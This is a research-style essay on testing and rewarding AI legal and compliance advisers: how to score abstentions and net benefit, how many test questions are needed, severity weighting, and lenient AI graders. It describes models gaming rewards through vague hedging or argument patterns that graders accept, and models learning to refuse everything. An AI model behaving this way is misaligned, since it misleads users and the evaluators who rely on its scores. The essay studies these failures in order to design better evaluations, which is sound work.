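A model can avoid the penalty for a wrong verdict by writing a vague reply such as "privacy rules are complex and depend on the circumstances". If the grader finds no verdict, the reply scores 0, the same as a clarifying question that would have settled the case. The user learns nothing from the vague reply and may take it as permission.

The measured abstention rate depends on the grader. In Moon's main test, an AI grader classed 12.7% of replies as abstentions stated in the first sentence and another 7.7% as abstentions not stated there. For another model, the AI grader found abstentions in 20% of replies, while a rule that looked for an explicit statement at the start found them in 1%.

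In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) show that a model can largely stop giving proper answers to legal questions when its reward ignores whether it commits to one. They trained Qwen3-8B on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question, rewarding citations, legal jargon and length but not correctness. The share of replies with a proper answer fell from 90% to 11%, and overall accuracy fell from 50% to 7%.

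But the length limit may have cut off the model's answers, in which case the model need not have learned to be evasive. Its replies grew until they reached the limit, and the instructions put the answer at the end. Sahoo and Shenk suggest asking for the answer first, rewarding correctness and penalising replies without a verdict. That penalty would discourage hedging, but it would also punish a model for asking about the admission dates.

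*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the reward for abstaining depend on the model's other attempts at the same question. If six other attempts all gave answers, the reward for abstaining is about −0.49 when all six were correct and +0.49 when all six were wrong. This discourages needless deferral, but a vague abstention still earns as much as a helpful one on the same question.

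A better reward would depend on what the reply lets the user do. The developer could take questions with known answers and remove one decisive fact from each, as LexPilot did with court cases. A simulated user would reveal the fact only if the model asked for it. With the larger rewards from the two-threshold rule and a penalty of 0.05 for asking, a clarifying question that leads to the right verdict would earn a net 0.45, while an off-target one followed by a referral would lose 0.05. Some training questions should be complete, so that the model also learns when asking is unnecessary.

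To grade a conditional answer, a developer could give a second model the reply along with each possible value of the missing fact, and check whether it reaches the right verdict on what the user should do. For a file with exact dates, "Exact dates rule out Safe Harbor" would pass because it gives the second model enough to reach that verdict, while "It depends on the data" would fail. A referral would earn credit only if the user could not have settled the matter by supplying a fact, and only if the reply named someone able to decide and the question they should answer.

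The second model could also judge replies that seem to give no verdict. If it predicts that the user would probably go ahead, the reward should treat the reply as "permitted", with the full penalty if the act is prohibited. If it can't tell what the user should do next, the reply should get a lower reward than a plain "I don't know", which at least lets the user know to look elsewhere. People should check a sample of these judgments, because the model being trained could learn wording that the second model accepts but that still confuses a hospital researcher.

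## How to score and test for one-sided errors

Penalizing one type of error more heavily in training doesn't guarantee the intended balance, so a developer has to test the finished system on questions with known answers and score each type of error separately.

### A test procedure

The order of the steps matters, because someone who has seen the results can pick the cost ratio that flatters the system.

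1. Write down what users will do with the answers, which error is worse and by how much (a ratio or a range), and what a deferral costs.
2. Set the pass mark and the number of questions.
3. Collect lawful and prohibited questions, including pairs that differ in one decisive fact.
4. Ask each question in several forms, with fixed choices and in free text, and in both neutral and hopeful wording.
5. Report both error rates with the counts behind them, and the deferral rate for lawful and prohibited questions separately.
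6. Compare the system with always answering "permitted", always answering "prohibited" and always deferring.
7. Count the most serious errors separately, and have people check the grader.

A range of ratios is often easier to agree on than a single number. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help surgeons choose between extensive and conservative surgery. Clinicians from several countries settled on risk thresholds for extensive surgery from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a surgeon accepts up to 19 unnecessary extensive operations for each one performed on a malignant tumour, and at 40%, up to 1.5. A hospital might similarly agree that wrongly clearing a dataset is 10 to 50 times as bad as wrongly blocking one.

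*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian medical rules, such as which medicines the government subsidises. Epstein's plan set a pass mark of 90% accuracy, but he raised it to 95% after seeing a round of results. He discloses the change and gives a clinical reason for it. The change didn't affect the verdict, because the best model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, scored 92.7% with a 95% interval from 87.1% to 96.0%, which includes both marks. With a narrower interval, it could have decided the verdict.

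The same benchmark shows why deferrals need their own column. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 73.7% of questions correctly and Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 54.7% correctly. But Haiku declined 20.4% of the questions and Luna declined none, so Haiku gave slightly fewer wrong answers (24.8% against 26.3%). Epstein ran Haiku through a different service, which may explain some of its deferrals, and nobody checked whether they were appropriate. Reporting separate deferral rates for lawful and prohibited questions would help with that check. A system that defers on half of the prohibited questions and 5% of the lawful ones is probably responding to real problems, while one that defers on 30% of each is not distinguishing between them.

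Developers should ask each question in several forms, because a model can lean one way on fixed choices and the other way in conversation, as Linzmayer and colleagues found in triage. Rewording a question can also change the answer. When Epstein rephrased 15 questions for ten models, the models' consistency ranged from 67% to 93%, whereas two identical runs of one model agreed 97.2% of the time. Developers should also ask both "May we share this?" and "Are we forbidden to share this?" A model that tends to say yes will give false permissions to the first question and false prohibitions to the second, so developers need both results to identify the cause.

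### Net benefit

Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures and found that accuracy and F1 can improve when a system misstates its probabilities. Suppose the permission threshold is 95.2% and a system estimates that an act is 80% likely to be lawful. If it reports 96% instead, it will answer "permitted" and be right four times out of five, so its accuracy rises even though its errors now do much more harm.

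They recommend reporting **net benefit**, which takes the cost ratio into account. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in 2006 in *Decision curve analysis*, as a way to judge whether a medical prediction model leads to better decisions. (Vickers is also one of Van Calster's co-authors.) Applied to regulatory guidance, the formula is

net benefit = (correct permissions − cost ratio × false permissions) / number of questions.

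*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares net benefit to a trader's profit. For regulatory guidance, correct permissions are the income, false permissions are the spending, and the cost ratio is the exchange rate. A model that always answers "prohibited" scores 0 because it gives no permissions, correct or false. False prohibitions don't appear in the formula, but each one lowers the score by removing a correct permission.

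The two systems compared earlier, A and B, were both 90% accurate on 700 lawful and 300 prohibited questions. At 20 to 1, their scores are far apart:

- A gave 680 correct permissions and 80 false ones, so it scores (680 − 1,600) / 1,000 = −0.92.
- B gave 620 correct permissions and 20 false ones, so it scores (620 − 400) / 1,000 = +0.22.

A's negative score means that refusing every request would be better than using A. B scores the same as a system that gives 22 correct permissions per 100 questions and no false ones.

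The standard formula doesn't include deferrals, but a developer can add them. If the penalty is 1 for a false prohibition and *a* for a deferral, each deferral on a lawful question adds 1 − *a* to the total and each deferral on a prohibited question subtracts *a*. Suppose *a* is 0.5 and B defers on 50 questions, of which it had wrongly prohibited 20, correctly permitted 20 and wrongly permitted 10. Its net benefit rises from 0.22 to 0.415. If B deferred on all 1,000 questions, it would score 0.2.

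In benefits advice, where the sensible default is to encourage people to apply, it is easier to score the prohibitions. The developer counts the correct ones and subtracts the false ones, multiplied by how many times worse each is than a false permission. Always answering "permitted" therefore scores 0. If a false prohibition is ten times as bad as a false permission, A scores +0.02 and B scores −0.52. Vickers and colleagues recommend this version when the usual practice is to treat everyone, and note that it never changes which option is best.

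### Finding where the ranking flips

Calculating net benefit at many cost ratios shows which system is best for whom.

| Cost ratio (false permission : false prohibition) | System A | System B | Always "permitted" | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 20 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.69 | Always "permitted" |
| 1 : 2 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.55 | A |
| 1 : 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | A and B tie |
| 5 : 1 | 0.28 | 0.52 | −0.80 | B |
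| 20 : 1 | −0.92 | 0.22 | −5.30 | B |
| 40 : 1 | −2.52 | −0.18 | −11.30 | Always "prohibited" |

The exact turning points are 1 to 11, 1 to 1 and 31 to 1. A hospital whose agreed range is 10 to 1 through 30 to 1 should choose B, and it doesn't need to agree on an exact ratio. If its range is 10 to 1 through 50 to 1, the test doesn't show which system to choose, and the hospital has to narrow the range or find a better system. A and B give only verdicts, so their errors stay the same in every row. For a system that outputs a probability, the developer should apply the matching permission threshold in each row, which changes the errors.

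*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) shows that net benefit can't be compared or averaged across thresholds without further assumptions, so averaging each column into one score isn't justified without them. The formula fixes the value of a correct permission at 1, while the penalty for a false one grows with the ratio, so the highest ratios would dominate the average.

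Scores from different tests aren't comparable either. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) criticizes net benefit because even a perfect system's score depends on the mix of cases. A perfect system would score 0.70 on this test and 0.90 on one where 90% of the questions concern lawful acts. The developer should compare systems on the same questions and then recalculate their scores for the mix expected in real use.

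### How many questions a rare error requires

A test may show no false permissions because the system is safe or because the test was too small. If the true false-permission rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent prohibited questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a clean result shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Medical researchers call this the **rule of three**. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it to estimate the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a drug's trials.

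To show that the false-permission rate is below 0.5%, a developer therefore needs about 600 questions whose right answer is "prohibited", and the model must not answer "permitted" to any of them. If 30% of the test questions concern prohibited acts, the whole test needs 2,000 questions. If the questions are sampled from real traffic and only 1% concern prohibited acts, it needs 60,000. The same calculation gives the 59 cases that the method of Tong and colleagues requires for a 5% limit.

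One false permission among the 600 raises the upper limit to about 0.8%. A test that allows one error needs about 950 prohibited questions to show a rate below 0.5%. The developer has to choose between these designs before testing, because adding questions until the result looks good makes a lucky pass more likely. Epstein acknowledges this weakness in his pass rule, which calls for more questions after an unclear result but sets no maximum.

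The questions must also be independent. If a model misreads one rule, it will probably fail every question about that rule, so 600 questions written from 60 legal issues may count as only 60 trials. The upper limit would then be 5%. The 64 emergencies in the triage study by Yamin and colleagues came from four underlying cases, so they had the same problem.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers of a "no events" report should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the grader detects only 80% of false permissions, the limit rises to 3/(0.8n), and the developer needs 750 prohibited questions instead of 600 for the same limit.

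### Weighting errors by severity

A single cost ratio weights all false permissions equally, but letting a hospital publish patients' names is worse than letting it skip a progress report. Researchers have suggested three ways to account for this.

One method is to rate the severity of each error. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open models and scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident fabrication) in half-point steps. It then used a formula from earthquake research to calculate how quickly each model's errors become rarer as severity rises. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got 58.6% of answers wrong. But with each extra point of severity, the number of errors at least that severe fell about 4.5-fold for DeepSeek and 13-fold for Ministral, so a larger share of DeepSeek's errors were serious. Of the 210 pairs of models, 85 had error rates within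 five percentage points of each other but clearly different severity patterns.

The general finding is sound, because a simple count of errors rated 3 or higher also separated 58 pairs with similar error rates. Wang's formula is less robust. It starts at a different point on the scale for each model. With the AI judges' scores, it started at 0.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and at 2.5 for Ministral-14B, so the two results cover different parts of the scale. Merging the nine levels into five preserved almost none of the models' ranking. The AI judges were also too harsh in about a third of the cases they scored 2.

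Developers have to look for severe errors directly. Wang had hoped to make testing much easier by predicting severe errors on hard questions from mild errors on easy ones, but the prediction was too low for 17 of the 21 models.

For regulatory guidance, the scale's more basic problem is that it measures how false an answer is, not how much harm it does. The hydrogen limit in the earlier example is only slightly wrong, but it may permit a dangerous tank. An invented court case cited for a correct conclusion would score near 4 but might cause no harm.

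Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, would instead fix weights in advance by each claim's subject. They rate background statements as low risk, claims that affect planning or paperwork as medium risk, and claims about deadlines, eligibility, custody, detention and other matters that are hard to undo as high risk. They ask benchmark designers to publish the weights and check whether other reasonable weights would change the results. For example, if one system makes 30 low-risk errors and 1 high-risk error, and another makes 10 and 3, the first is better only if a high-risk error is more than ten times as bad as a low-risk one.

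This is so far only a proposal. Taranukhin and Shwartz tested their labels on 18 answers they had written themselves, and they leave comparing the weights with real harm to later research. They estimate that a benchmark of 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time.

Their categories also don't distinguish errors by direction. In their main example, a person who lost a case against a US federal agency has 60 days to appeal, and an assistant says 30. On day 10 this error only rushes the person, but on day 40 it is a false prohibition that may lead them to give up a good appeal. The opposite error, saying 60 days when the limit is 30, is a false permission to wait. All of these would count as high-risk deadline errors. To capture the difference, each test question needs two weights, one for a wrong "permitted" and one for a wrong "prohibited".

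The third approach is a hard gate, which fails an answer for a single serious fault, however good the rest is. In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used one to test a small Llama model on 300 questions about renting a home in New South Wales. They listed seven faults, including law from the wrong jurisdiction, a fabricated citation, an unsupported deadline and a failure to ask or refer when necessary. Two legal experts checked every answer against the list.

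Adding safeguards, such as checking each statement against its source, raised accuracy only from 82.3% to 84.0% but cut the share of answers with a serious fault from 20.7% to 5.7%. Two intermediate versions were both 83.7% accurate, but 11.7% of one's answers and 8.0% of the other's had a serious fault. That gap is only 11 answers, so the overall fall is much stronger evidence that accuracy does not reveal serious faults.

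A gate's results depend heavily on how experts apply it. The final version got 48 answers wrong, but only 17 of its answers had a serious fault, so the experts must have judged at least 31 wrong answers not serious enough to fail. The list of seven faults also doesn't separate the two directions of error, since an unsupported statement about an obligation could impose a duty or remove one. Needless refusal isn't on the list, so a system could pass the gate by refusing everything. Liang and colleagues guard against this by also reporting how often the system chose the right kind of response, which rose from 68.3% to 88.7%.

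A gate on individual answers shouldn't be applied directly to whole systems. If one serious false permission disqualified a system, a system that makes this error on 0.1% of prohibited questions would fail a test of 600 such questions 45% of the time, and a vendor could improve its chances by running a shorter test. It is better to set a maximum rate for the worst false permissions, with enough questions to check it, and to use net benefit with the two weights for everything else.

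### Graders that lean one way

Lawyers rarely have time to read thousands of answers, so developers often use a language model as the grader, which can make one-sided errors of its own. In *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026), two annotators labelled whether chatbots' answers respected the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and four models then judged the same answers. The table shows the results when the prompt listed principles from the Declaration, with rates calculated from the published counts.

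| Judge | Violations missed | Compliant answers wrongly flagged | Borderline answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.2% | 11.2% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.0% | 8.6% | 45% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20.9% | 6.8% | 53% |
| Fanar (a Qatari model) | 74.3% | 0.9% | 91% |

Three of the four judges missed violations at a rate at least twice their false alarm rate. Raw counts would not show this for Gemini, which missed 198 violations and wrongly flagged 195 compliant answers, because there were about twice as many compliant answers as violating ones. Fanar's figures exclude about a third of the answers because its safety filter blocked them.

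Adding four worked examples to the prompt made the first three judges more lenient and Fanar stricter, though Fanar still missed 55% of violations. A developer therefore has to recheck a judge after any change to its prompt.

Some of the missed violations may be reasonable disagreements. The two annotators also wrote the questions, and they counted it as a violation to agree that police should patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily based on crime statistics. Someone who disputes that label would say the lenient judges were right.

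A lenient grader does more damage when its verdicts are used as training rewards. Suppose the penalty for a false permission is 20 and the grader misses three-quarters of them. The average penalty is then 5, and the probability of lawfulness above which the model learns to say "permitted" falls from 95.2% to 83.3%. For an act with a 90% chance of being lawful, training would teach the model to say "permitted", although "prohibited" is the better answer under the developer's intended penalties.

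The result gets worse if the misses follow a pattern. Raad and colleagues found that most violations came with reasonable-sounding arguments about efficiency or safety. If a grader always accepts such arguments, a model can learn to attach one to every "permitted" answer and avoid the penalty completely.

False alarms push training the other way, and a few are enough when the penalty ratio is high. If the grader wrongly flags more than 5% of correct permissions, each with a penalty of 20, the average penalty for permitting an act that is certainly lawful exceeds 1. Wrongly prohibiting the same act carries a penalty of only 1, so the model learns to prohibit everything. The first three judges in the table all had false-alarm rates above 5%, though on human rights questions rather than compliance questions. A developer should measure both of a grader's error rates on labelled answers before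 using it for training.

When a test has an answer key, the grader doesn't need to judge the law. It only has to report what a reader would take the answer to mean ("permitted", "prohibited" or neither), and ordinary software can compare that with the key. Epstein avoided AI graders altogether by requiring exact matches, but his software at first rejected correct answers such as "the entire limb" because the key said "entire_limb". He fixed this by listing the possible answers, which also made those questions easier to guess.

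### Questions on which experts disagree

Test designers often resolve disagreements before finalizing the answer key, as Liang and colleagues did. This is appropriate when a disagreement comes from a mistake. In other cases, forcing a consensus makes the law look clearer than it is, and a system that correctly reports the doubt loses marks.

At least two experts should label each question separately and give reasons, because the right treatment depends on why they disagree:

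- If one expert overlooked a provision, correct the label.
- If they assumed different facts, label the question "needs more information" and accept a reply that asks for the missing fact.
- If they agree on the facts but the authorities conflict, label it "unsettled". Taranukhin and Shwartz would credit a system for pointing out the conflict and penalise it for presenting one side as settled law.

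Unsettled questions need a separate score, because neither verdict counts as an error. Epstein included five questions on immunisation where the official guideline gives no instruction, and 82% of the models' answers gave one anyway. He paired each with a similar question that has a definite answer, so a model couldn't do well by always saying that the evidence was insufficient. The models answered both questions correctly in only 23 of 140 pairs. Five questions on one subject can't show how common the problem is, but the paired design would work equally well for legal questions.

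When a system gives a verdict on an unsettled question, the developer should record whether it was "lawful" or "prohibited", because these verdicts show which way the system leans, as the edge cases did in triage. The developer can also score the whole test twice, first counting "lawful" as the correct answer to every unsettled question and then counting "prohibited". If a different system scores better the second time, the choice between them depends on a legal question that the test can't resolve.

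Experts can agree on a wrong answer key, and Epstein's key had only one author. One of his questions asked how long a teenager needs preventive treatment after rheumatic fever. His key gave at least ten years, based on a 2017 review, but the guideline had changed to five years in 2020. Nineteen of the 28 models gave the current rule and were marked wrong, and a directional test would have recorded their answers as too permissive. When most models contradict the key in the same direction, an expert should recheck the source. The expert should also recheck a random sample of answers marked correct, because reviewing only the apparent failures can raise the system's score but never lower it.
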